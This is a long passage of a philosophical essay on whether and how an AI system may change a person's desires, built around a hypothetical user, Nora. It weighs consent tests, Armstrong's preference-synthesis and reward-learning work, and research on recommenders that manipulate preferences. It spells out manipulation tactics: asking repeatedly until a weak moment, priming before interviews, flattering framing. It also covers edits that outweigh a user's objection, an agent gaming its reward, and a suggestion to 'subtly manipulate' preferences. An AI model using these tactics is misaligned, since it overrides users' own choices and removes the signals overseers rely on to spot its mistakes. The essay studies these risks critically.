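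The hardest objection to later consent concerns sex. A man who ignores a woman's refusal because he is sure she won't mind afterwards commits rape. Chwang suspects that we confuse later consent with gratitude when we imagine such a case. For those who are unconvinced, he offers another explanation, that a refusal at the time usually outweighs consent given at another time when something so intimate is at stake. This also explains why a woman's agreement yesterday doesn't license sex if she refuses today. A person's loves and hopes seem intimate enough for a similar rule. Under that rule, Nora's present refusal outweighs any later approval from her that the assistant can promise.

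Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if asked under suitable conditions. It avoids the problem of self-caused approval because the imagined question comes before the edit. Dworkin uses it to defend some paternalistic laws, asking what fully rational people would accept as protection against their own weaknesses. It is useful when the person can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient. But it has all the difficulties of idealization, and nobody has actually given permission. Dworkin himself wants strict limits on it. The authorities must prove how serious and likely the harm is, and choose the alternative that restricts liberty least, even at great expense. By that standard, the assistant should try to cure Nora's insomnia before it edits her desires about music.

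### When an intervention changes the judge

Governments that want to help people without coercing them have a similar problem with approval. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use "nudge" for a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option available, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a cafeteria menu. Their test for a good nudge is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains that a nudge passes this test if the person, after being nudged, would be glad of it given all the evidence, unlimited time and no irrational habits of thought.

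The test works well for someone who wants to be healthy but keeps eating cake. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes people who already have a clear preference, people with a self-control problem, and people whose preference the nudge creates. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins) quotes Sunstein's examples of Mary, whose preference comes from a default rule, and Thomas, whose preference comes from how an adviser framed his options. Sunstein accepts that such people will be happy afterwards and possibly grateful, sometimes even if they didn't want the nudge in advance.

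In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the test is indeterminate for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way. They suggest that a direct appeal to welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the lives are comparable. An optimizer could exploit this indeterminacy. If Nora would approve of either life once she was living it, the test lets the assistant choose the one that is easier to provide.

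Pettigrew tries to repair the consent test by asking the person both before and after their desires change. He imagines a man who prefers to remain child-free but would be delighted with parenthood if a government nudged him into adopting. Under the repaired test, the man's objection beforehand seems to block the nudge. But Pettigrew also describes someone who would choose parenthood both before and after, even though it would make him value his life far less.

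| | Value he places on child-free life | Value he places on life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Pettigrew has each man choose on behalf of all his selves, by taking a weighted average of what they value. Suppose the present self gets a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4. Remaining child-free would leave each man's values unchanged, so its score is simply the value he gives it now. For the happy parent, adopting scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, against 12 for remaining child-free. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, against 120 for remaining child-free. Applied to these averages, the test forbids nudging the unhappy parent but permits nudging the happy one after all, which Pettigrew accepts.

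The repair suits a man who is making up his own mind, but an editor can exploit it. Pettigrew holds that people must give their future selves at least some weight, unless they find those selves' values morally abhorrent. With the weights above, adopting beats remaining child-free if the future self values parenthood at more than 24. If that value is 128, any weight above 1/30 is enough. A contented choir singer's values aren't abhorrent, so the assistant can get Nora's treatment through the test by making her contented enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replied in 2022 that Pettigrew's method treats future selves like other people and assumes we can compare how strongly different selves value things. If we can't, both the assistant's figure of 128 and the test are meaningless.

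### Asking with the stimulator off

Doctors in the Netherlands once had to decide whether to ask a patient about his treatment while he was manic or while he was lucid but bedridden. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes the patient, a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, and the stimulation relieved his disability. But it also made him manic, and a mood stabilizer didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. The doctors couldn't find a setting that relieved his motor symptoms without making him manic. When they adjusted the stimulation so that his mood and insight returned to normal, his motor symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed.

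The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, lucid but bedridden, or on a chronic psychiatric ward with it, able to move but manic. The doctors judged that he was competent to decide while the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

His case was extreme, but *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* lists mania among the most common psychiatric disorders after this treatment. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old who, two days after his operation, attacked staff and relatives and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation.

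Nobody meant to make the Dutch patient manic, so the original operation wasn't a desire edit. Consent to treatment for a tremor would hardly have covered mania, so once the doctors knew what the stimulation did, they needed a new decision from him. He might have given the same answer with the stimulator on as he did with it off, but the doctors would then have been relying on a mental state that they had produced and that he was deciding whether to continue. Someone who can set a patient's state before asking can often determine the answer.

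The unstimulated state wasn't neutral either. A man who can't get out of bed has a strong reason to accept almost any treatment that will get him up. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt more authentic when stimulated and found his unstimulated life alienating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation rather than the patient's report. The doctors' procedure is defensible even if Kraemer is right. They needed to know that he could reason in the unstimulated state and that the treatment he was judging hadn't shaped his answer, but not which state was the real him.

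A stimulator also has an advantage over Arneson's pill, because doctors can turn it down and ask the patient again. But a manic patient may refuse to let them. He could guard against this by agreeing, while lucid, to have it turned down once a year whatever he says at the time.

### Instructions to ignore oneself

An agreement like that is a self-binding directive. People with bipolar disorder sometimes write one while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a future manic episode even if they refuse treatment then. Dworkin's model is Odysseus, who has his men tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore whatever he says when he hears the Sirens. Dworkin thinks they may ignore his later change of mind because it is what he wanted to guard against.

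Like someone who writes a typical directive, the Dutch patient decided while lucid how his mania should be handled, but he chose to let it continue rather than keep it from running his life. Anyone who respects the directive because it comes from a competent person has to respect his choice as well, however strange it looks.

Directives work best when the altered state is temporary. Once past the Sirens, Odysseus can tell his crew whether he is glad they kept him tied up. A woman with bipolar disorder can revise her directive between episodes. But if Nora writes one that says "never let me be content with the choir", and the assistant edits her anyway, she will never return to the state in which she wrote it. Her earlier self and her later one are then in conflict over the directive, as happened with Ann's record. In an example of Parfit's, a young Russian expects to lose his socialist ideals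 when he inherits a fortune, and tells his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he does. This would remove the conflict, because only the later self would still exist, but most of us would not accept that a husband stops existing when his politics change.

Lucidity doesn't always give a person enough authority over their later self, either. Chwang imagines a creature that is confused for its whole life except for five minutes. It usually enjoys wearing a red hat, but in those minutes it decides that the hat is demeaning and commands others never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang isn't sure what they should do. Most people would probably give the hat back, which would break a rule of always following the clearest-headed self.

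### What people refuse to have enhanced

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin's *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (2008) provides some evidence about which edits people would accept. It reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), the researchers first had people rate 19 traits by how fundamental each is to a person's identity. People rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness as the least fundamental, and mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness as the most.

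People were much more reluctant to enhance the traits they considered fundamental. They were more willing to take a pill for concentration than one for social comfort, and the concern they cited most was authenticity. How morally acceptable they found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. So their reluctance seems to have come mainly from wanting to protect who they were, rather than from moral disapproval. A right to refuse changes to one's desires serves the same purpose.

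But advertising taglines easily weakened people's reluctance to change fundamental traits. When a tagline presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. The participants were healthy people considering imaginary drugs, and someone who likes an advertisement may still refuse the pill. Still, the assistant would hardly need to lie to Nora to use the same framing. It could offer to let out the singer she has always been instead of offering to take away her ambition.

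### Who chooses when to ask

A persuader can also keep asking until the person is in a mood to accept. Suppose Nora has a 5 per cent chance each evening of being tired or sad enough to say yes. If the assistant asks her once, it will probably fail. If it asks on 60 evenings, and her moods on different evenings are independent, the chance that she says yes at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The assistant needs only one yes, because once her desires have been changed she won't want to reopen the question.

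Doctors and lawmakers know some remedies for this. Somebody with no stake in the answer could ask the question, in wording fixed beforehand, and Nora could be required to say yes on three dates that the assistant didn't choose. If she still has a 5 per cent chance of saying yes each time, the chance that she says yes all three times is 1 in 8,000, so she would be well protected against consenting just because she was having a bad evening.

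The three interviews would protect her much less against the assistant, which can use the weeks between them to raise the 5 per cent chance that she says yes. It can play her recordings of choirs, introduce her to placid people and let the rejection letters arrive on Mondays. If it raises the chance of each yes to 90 per cent, she will pass all three interviews about 73 per cent of the time. She will be calm and well informed, and will tell the interviewer that nobody has pressured her.

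## Building a person's meta-preferences into an AI's goal

The assistant could prepare Nora for all three interviews because it gained from her agreement and had weeks to influence her. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for ways to remove the motive and the opportunity for such influence. In his programme, an AI works out what a person wants, including what she wants to want, and combines the results into a single goal. The AI should gain nothing by influencing what it learns about her.

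### From precedence to weights

Armstrong started from a flaw in methods that infer preferences from behaviour. One of these, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a person knows her own reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for her, and tries to maximize it. But an addict may keep buying a drug while saying he wants to stop. In *Learning (meta-)preferences* (c. 2016), Armstrong points out that the AI could take either the purchases or the statement as the addict's true preference, and the design gives it no basis for choosing between them.

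He proposes correcting the preferences inferred from a person's behaviour by removing biases, but only those the person regards as biases at some level of preference. Higher-level preferences can also allow exceptions. For example, someone may want her choice between two things not to depend on a third thing she doesn't choose, yet still take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. Her choice then depends on the largest slice being there, but a third-order preference can approve of the exception.

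In this early version, higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones. Armstrong grants that a wish to stop procrastinating shouldn't win if stopping would reduce the person's imagination too much, but he doesn't see how to weigh the two. In the research agenda he published in June 2019, he does weigh higher-order preferences against lower ones, so a vague desire to fit some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. Arneson's love for Sam would therefore survive a mild wish, perhaps picked up from a book, to be less attached to people.

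### The first reaction to a question

The agenda's basic unit is the partial preference, which exists inside a person's mental model and compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Armstrong looks inside mental models because behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from her irrationality. He chooses to make this assumption, and one commenter tested whether such assumptions are needed with "simple John", who has no values and sleeps, collects flowers or kills cats as a random generator dictates. In the discussion of *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, Armstrong conceded that an AI would project human traits onto John and probably treat him as a crazy but basically human person. An AI looking for higher-order preferences could similarly credit Nora with opinions about her own desires that she doesn't have.

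Most of a person's preferences aren't in her mind at any given moment. To find them, Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals, defined in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A hypothetical is a short event, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, that would make the person think about a situation and judge it. It has to be the first such event in, say, a week, so that no earlier one has influenced her. She doesn't have to answer, and usually nobody asks her anything, because the AI estimates how she would react.

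The question can be one she has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up. But she has to judge it as she is now, whereas coherent extrapolated volition is based on what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster.

Armstrong keeps the questions short to limit the AI's influence, but this may mean relying on less considered answers. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone what she would pay for a small violin. Her answers vary with the time of day and with whether the seller describes it, accurately, as handmade. An AI could find these patterns with unlimited hypotheticals, but in practice it could ask only one or two questions before her attitude to the violin changed and tainted further answers. A commenter asked whether the first answers might be the tainted ones, since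 people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. This worry is reasonable in Nora's case, because her first reaction to losing her ambition might only be alarm at an unfamiliar idea.

Another commenter asked whether such questions reveal a preference or force the person to invent one that she then defends. Armstrong expects a bit of both. He thinks the later defence doesn't matter, because the AI isn't supposed to carry out all the hypothetical interventions. His reply answers the worry as long as the AI can predict Nora's reactions without asking her. If it can't, it has to ask, and she may start defending what she said, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments.

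### Adding up what Nora wants

*Resolving human values completely and adequately* gives each value a weight from 0 to 100 and lets values endorse or reject one another on a scale from −1 to 1. To adjust a lower value, the AI multiplies each higher value's weight by its endorsement of the lower value and adds the results to the lower value's weight, which can't fall below zero.

A person can reject a desire without wanting the opposite. In Armstrong's example, someone who isn't worried about her weight doesn't want slimness to count, but she has no wish to be fat. Nora can likewise wish she cared less about her quartets without wishing them to fail.

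Suppose her wish to compose has a weight of 10 and her wish for peaceful evenings has a weight of 6. Her wish to care less about composing has a weight of 3 and is a full rejection of the first wish. Whether composing or peace counts for more depends on the rule for combining these weights.

| Rule | Composing | Peace | Which counts for more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher orders take precedence | 0 | 6 | Peace |
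| Weights | 10 − 3 = 7 | 6 | Composing |
| Weights, and a third-order distrust of 2 towards the wish to care less | 10 − (3 − 2) = 9 | 6 | Composing |
| Weights, but the AI counts composing as three wishes of 3, 3 and 4 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 6 | Peace |

The last row describes the same Nora as the second, but her wish to care less now takes 3 from each of three wishes, so it removes 9 instead of 3. Armstrong expects machine learning to group similar preferences before the AI adds them up, and in this example the grouping affects the result more than Nora's view of her own ambition does. In his own toy example, about a robot that sorts eggs and cubes, a single meta-preference of weight 2 also completely removes two lower-level preferences, of weights 2 and 1.

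Giving meta-preferences weight instead of precedence protects the love in Arneson's example, but it works against the unwilling addict. His craving can now outweigh his wish to be rid of it, as happened with Parfit's addict. His health and family may still help outweigh the craving, but his opinion of it no longer decides the outcome by itself.

The weighted sum also favours compromise. Suppose a full evening of composing satisfies only the first wish and a full evening off satisfies only the second. With the weights in the second row, these options score 7 and 6. If Nora could compose in the mornings and satisfy 80% of the first wish and 70% of the second, the score would be 7 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.7 = 9.8. An AI with this goal would have reason to help her rearrange her day, and its score would not rise if it made her want less.

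These figures need a common scale. If the AI measured composing in bars of music and peace in hours of sleep, one more bar would count for more than one more hour. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, Armstrong rescales each preference by the gap between the best and worst outcomes the person could achieve for it. A commenter objected that two people with the same values would then get different results if one was more capable. Armstrong replied that the gap is supposed to include the person's full impact, so it would be huge for someone about to program an AI. That clarifies the measure, but not why each hour of Nora's sleep should count for less because she has found a way to get more of it.

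For preferences about a person's own identity, Armstrong considers replacing the sum with something close to a minimum. Under a sum, enough peace can make up for the loss of Nora's ambition, but under a strict minimum it can't, because only her least satisfied preference counts. A near-minimum gives these preferences more force than a weight but less than a veto, and would suit people who care about remaining the person who loves Sam or writes quartets.

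### Preferences about the method

People can also have preferences about how an AI should combine their preferences. A philosopher, for example, might want higher-order preferences to count for more. Armstrong allows for this by running more than one method and averaging the results, weighting each method by how strongly the person endorses it. The standard method gets a default weight.

Suppose Nora has a preference of weight 1 for a method that doubles the weight of higher-order wishes. That method gives composing a score of 10 − 6 = 4, while the standard method gives it 7. If the standard method has a default weight of 4, the weighted average is (4 × 7 + 1 × 4)/5 = 6.4, and composing still beats peace. If the default weight is 1, the average is 5.5 and peace wins. The designers choose the default weight, so they can determine which option wins without changing any of Nora's preferences.

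*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* expresses doubt that people are reliable about meta-reasoning at all. It argues that people often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if an AI implemented them, so each added step of it is a reason to trust the AI less. The paper accepts that Armstrong's scheme needs meta-reasoning, because the scheme consults people in isolated moments instead of building an explicit model of them that would supply consistency. It also argues that the scheme has too many hand-designed parts, and compares it to early image recognition, when researchers designed features by hand before larger models with more computing power did better.

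Armstrong gave a partial answer when someone else complained that many people have terrible meta-preferences. He said he would give more weight to preferences than to meta-preferences in those cases. This might well produce better results, but someone other than the person who holds the meta-preferences would presumably have to decide which ones are terrible.

One could also object to combining all of a person's preferences into a single utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong says he wants stability. He thinks that people who gain more control over their own minds will come under pressure towards utility functions anyway, and might otherwise drift somewhere nobody chose. He rejects reflective equilibrium, in which people revise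 their preferences and meta-preferences until they agree, because people can reach it easily by having very simple preferences. He says his own method is messy in order to lose as little as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, with no common scale. If composing and peace are incommensurable for Nora, the figures of 7 and 6 don't measure anything. A commenter on *Synthesising divergent preferences* worried instead that people would regret fixing the scale once and for all. He preferred to keep options open and treat the synthesis as a second-best plan for use under pressure. Armstrong replied that any scale based on expected future differences has this feature, and that he was entirely convinced there were no true values for philosophers to find.

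Armstrong later tried the method on himself by ranking the Star Wars films in *Preference synthesis illustrated* (2020). He wondered whether the meta-preferences he used were genuine, and concluded that his ranking hadn't existed until he made it and could have come out differently. A little arbitrariness is harmless in a film ranking, but it is more worrying when the result will guide how an AI treats someone's deepest attachments.

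His *Ultra-simplified research agenda* focuses mostly on giving an AI a human theory of mind, and leaves meta-preferences to be dealt with "somehow" at the end. By the time of the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he was working on how an AI should extend a concept when the world changes enough to break it. He compares this to physics, where an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. In a later comment, Armstrong described the aim as having an AI construct reasonable extensions of human values. The same problem would arise for Nora if an AI had to apply her idea of "composing" to music it had largely written for her.

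### Learning that the learner cannot steer

In 2016 Armstrong thought an AI could avoid manipulating people by learning from data it couldn't affect, such as their behaviour over the previous year. The 2019 agenda similarly aims at a person's preferences at or around one moment. Armstrong notes that a short period gives passing urges too much influence, while a longer one leaves more room for manipulation and drift.

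His other protection deals with the AI's motive. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had already described a conflict between following present values and learning new ones, which gives an AI a reason to manipulate the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two ways a learning process can go wrong.

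In one example, a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The child scores 10 with the banker's goal and 1 with the doctor's goal, because the banker's goal is easier to achieve. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child knows about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
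|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world, and the learner just finds out which world it is in. Let *R* be a possible goal, *h* the complete history of what the learner has done and observed, and *w* a possible world. For every goal and history, the learner's conclusions must then satisfy

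*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *w*) × *P*(*w* | *h*),

where the sum covers all possible worlds and *P*(*R* | *w*) doesn't depend on what the learner does.

A process is unriggable if, at every stage, no course of action changes the goal that the learner expects, on average, to end up with. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the second row of the table shows an unriggable process that can be influenced. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her makes the child certain of banking and asking him makes the child certain of medicine. The process is influenceable because no fact about that world settles the right goal, but it is still unriggable because asking either parent gives the same chance of each career beforehand.

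An unriggable learner can still do damage. Armstrong and colleagues describe an AI that is about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide whether it plays white or black. Its goal is to win, but before the toss it can reverse that goal so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Whether or not it does, the chance that its goal will be a win for white is 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the AI does better by reversing the goal, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

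Riggable learning is worse because it can lead the child to choose an action that is worse for both goals. Suppose asking the mother takes one point off the child's score whichever goal turns out to be right. In the third row, the child still asks her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father scores only 1. The child isn't learning which career is right, but choosing the easier one.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid with a parent on either side, money above and a stethoscope below. Each move lowered the score by 0.1. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The ordinary learner avoided them, stayed evenly unsure which goal was right, and took the money. It scored an average of 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 by the parents' standard. An assistant could fail Nora in the same way by not asking whether she still wants to compose,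 if it expects her to say yes and composing is hard to help with.

As a remedy, they let the goal depend on what would have happened under a default course of action that the AI didn't choose. They compare this to telling an AI to maximize whatever someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what the message would otherwise have been. In the grid, an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would have said went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

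For Nora, the goal might be whatever she would have wanted if she had never had an assistant. This removes the assistant's reason to steer her answers, but it also ignores anything she has come to want through honest help. If the assistant found her a teacher who changed what she wants to write, her new aims wouldn't count. Armstrong and colleagues admit that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

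### Arguments, cycles and refusals

Many people have a conditional meta-preference such as "if an argument convinces me that something is good, I want to want it." Such a preference can undo the restriction to short questions, because the right series of arguments could convince a person of almost anything. Armstrong therefore accepts these preferences only if a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person could convince them. He adds that a wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing might cancel itself out, since many different theories can sound convincing.

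One of Armstrong's examples shows that even a short description can do harm. Someone who has never thought about liposuction would oppose it after a description beginning "lazy people can cheat by", but not after one beginning "efficient people can optimise by". The assistant could sway Nora the same way in a sentence. Armstrong proposes averaging over futures in which people develop their views naturally, without undue influence from the AI. He acknowledges that he still has to define those futures, and calls this a critical problem. As he notes in *Synthesising divergent preferences*, even without bad intentions, the result depends on which arguments a person would meet before the AI treats her preferences as fixed.

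Preferences can also reject one another in a circle. Imagine that Nora's gloomy decisions tell her to ignore what she decides when cheerful, with a weight of 6, and her cheerful decisions tell her to ignore what she decides when gloomy, with a weight of 4. Armstrong's early method takes the preferences in every possible order, adjusts each by those that come before it, and averages the results:

- If the gloomy preference comes first, it keeps its weight of 6 and reduces the cheerful one to 0.
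- If the cheerful preference comes first, it keeps its weight of 4 and reduces the gloomy one to 2.
- On average, the gloomy preference has a weight of 4 and the cheerful one has a weight of 2.

A commenter suggested adjusting all the preferences at once and repeating the step indefinitely, but warned that the weights might never settle. If both of Nora's preferences started with a weight of 5, both would alternate between 0 and 5 forever. Averaging over the orders in which the preferences could be adjusted does give an answer, 2.5 for each. Armstrong says the method offers no real insight, and he lists self-referring preferences among the agenda's unsolved problems. The agenda therefore does not yet fully protect someone who wants nobody to interfere with any of her preferences, including this one.

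People may also reject the result simply because an AI produced it. Under the heading "You're not the boss of me!", Armstrong describes people who would, on principle, say their values differed from whatever the AI computed. He thinks the AI may as well ignore the objection if a person would object equally to every result. If some results would bother her less, it can treat her resistance as one more thing to reduce and trade off. This is sensible if Nora is only being contrary, but she might say the same thing because the AI has misjudged her values.

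### What a fixed goal still allows

Preventing the AI from steering what it learns doesn't determine what it may do to Nora afterwards. Fixing the goal beforehand removes the main reason to make her easier to please, because an AI that turned her into a contented singer would still score itself by the wishes she had as a composer. Like the recorded veto, a fixed goal also stops the AI from getting around her objection to an edit by changing her highest preference first, because the objection stays in the goal.

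But the goal includes the objection only as a weight. Suppose the finished goal gives a weight of 7 to composing and 4 to Nora's wish that nobody alter her desires without asking. Secretly making her obsessed with work would raise her success as a composer from 40% to 100% of what she hopes for. That gains 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 and loses 4, so the AI edits her desires, even though it learned her preferences honestly and is pursuing them faithfully. To prevent this, the designers would have to add a veto.

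The goal can also give the AI a new reason to edit a person's desires. Armstrong imagines an AI that predicts a person will later give some value a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and therefore gives it a weight of 5. Whichever weight she ends up with will differ from the AI's. If she also values agreeing with the AI's goal, the AI has a reason to manipulate her until her own weight is 5. Armstrong grants that she might find this dubious.

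Letting her update the goal would avoid the mismatch, but the AI would then be learning while it acts, so its influence on her would matter again. Dynamic reward models, which allow for preferences that change over time, face the same difficulty. Armstrong's agenda allows people to grow in skill and knowledge under a fixed goal. Armstrong suggests that they might also let their values change within certain areas, with some loss of efficiency.

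In the agenda, Armstrong also discusses people who reject the synthesis. He says that most people's other preferences should stop the AI from forcibly rewriting them to want what it has computed. He considers involving people in the construction so that they accept the result more readily. But he also suggests that if we are confident the result is fairly safe, we might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" people's preferences towards it.

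When a commenter asked why anyone would want this manipulation, Armstrong replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that when a machine tells someone her true preferences, she will probably insist that they are slightly different. The manipulation would compensate for that rebellious impulse. The commenter suggested letting people rebel and change the goal if they think that is what they want. The commenter argued that people might learn over time that being capricious with their AI serves them badly, whereas people who caught it manipulating them would trust it less and rebel more.

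The commenter's proposal would also help preserve signs of the AI's mistakes. If the AI has counted Nora's love of composing as three small wishes and nearly cancelled it, her saying "that isn't what I want" may be the only sign of the mistake. Manipulating her into agreement would remove that sign.

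## Using meta-preferences to limit how AI systems influence people

In Armstrong's synthesis, Nora's wish that nobody alter her desires without asking is one weighted part of the AI's goal, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Designers could instead leave the goal unchanged and use such wishes to rule out some ways of pursuing it. Recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, songs or posts someone sees next, are a good place to start because they may already be changing what their users want.

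A recommender predicts what people will choose. It can get better at this by learning more about them or by making them more predictable. Suppose a man who used to watch all sorts of films now watches only car-chase films. His viewing record doesn't show whether the recommender discovered this taste or created it.

### Tastes that people want to acquire

An obvious remedy is to stop recommenders from changing tastes at all. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) discusses several attempts. One chooses content based on what a user would have wanted if he had never used the system. Another penalizes the system for making his tastes differ from what they would have become under random recommendations.

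Ashton and Franklin object that these remedies ignore what the user thinks of the change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because disliking them rules out a lot of cooking. A cooking app that slowly changed this taste would benefit its user, but a ban on influence would forbid it.

They sort people's attitudes to their own tastes into four kinds.

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
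|---|---|---|
| Likes having this attitude | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this attitude | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A person has a guilty pleasure if she enjoys a film but wishes she didn't, and a guilty hatred if she hates exercise and is annoyed with herself for hating it. Ashton and Franklin point out that a person with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it, so they add "conative preferences", which are about what one will prefer in the future. A recommender can go wrong by changing tastes against these preferences or by keeping someone stuck with a taste she wants to outgrow.

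This distinction improves the permission rule, because an editor needs to know what a person thinks of the change, and her opinion of her current taste is only a rough guide to that. But the rule still doesn't cover how the change is made. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "preference-change preferences" for preferences about how one's preferences form. The mushroom hater might welcome cooking lessons but refuse hypnosis, even if both would work. A rule that checked only whether he wanted to like mushrooms would permit the hypnosis.

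Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, repeat his view that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. This is sensible when working out what would be good for someone, but less so when deciding whether they have given permission, because someone who only mildly objects to hypnosis has still refused it.

Franklin and colleagues also regard the usual conditions for idealization, such as full information and time to reflect, as meta-preferences themselves, because some people feel that their real preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. If so, a designer who asks only what Nora would want when calm is already favoring one meta-preference over another.

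Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask beforehand whether the user minds. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. But a recommender would have to describe the item's effect on the viewer, which is much harder to know than its content. Users are also unlikely to answer such a question before every short clip, so the system would have to ask about broad kinds of change. As Nora's case showed, broad consent can easily cover too much.

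They also suggest that recommenders tell users which preferences they have inferred from their behaviour. If the system wrongly concludes that a user likes 1970s musicals, he can correct it, and it can then treat his recent viewing as an anomaly. This would catch some mistakes. But the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended opinions they had never held, give some reason to worry that a user will accept a mistaken inference and start to justify it.

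Ashton and Franklin concede that none of this would end manipulation, because a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and "thereby legitimately change their preferences". They don't know how easy this would be, but they think meta-preferences are more stable than other preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change that wish too. But the restaurant isn't trying to change it, whereas a system that gained from changing it would try many approaches and could keep the ones that worked.

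The word "legitimately" is too generous, even on their own account. This is Zinke's method of changing the highest preference first, and a user can have a preference against that too.

### Which Alice, and which Bob?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. Like the crew who tied Odysseus to the mast, the assistant has to decide which instruction to obey.

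The case is worse if the assistant influenced the change. Suppose its training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her to eat vegetables. So it ignores her original request and supports her old habits. Alice ends up satisfied and approves of what it did, though she would have been horrified at the time she made the request.

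To compare ways of handling such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts in steps and collects rewards. The usual model has a single fixed reward function. Theirs, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts, written *M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*<sub>θ</sub>⟩:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the outside world.
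- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states θ of the person, which include whatever affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, θ<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the AI's action.
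- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to a step.

The transition rule includes the person's cognitive state, θ, so the AI's actions can change the person as well as the world. In the model, a person in any cognitive state can evaluate any step, so Alice on Monday can judge what the assistant does on Friday. The model doesn't determine whose judgement should count.

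In the main example, an AI chooses each day whether to leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. The theories turn him into a conspiracy theorist or keep him one. If the AI leaves him alone, he returns to his original outlook. The original Bob gives 10 points to a day of being left alone and −100 to a day of conspiracy theories. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to the theories. If Bob starts with his original outlook, the results over three days depend on who scores them.

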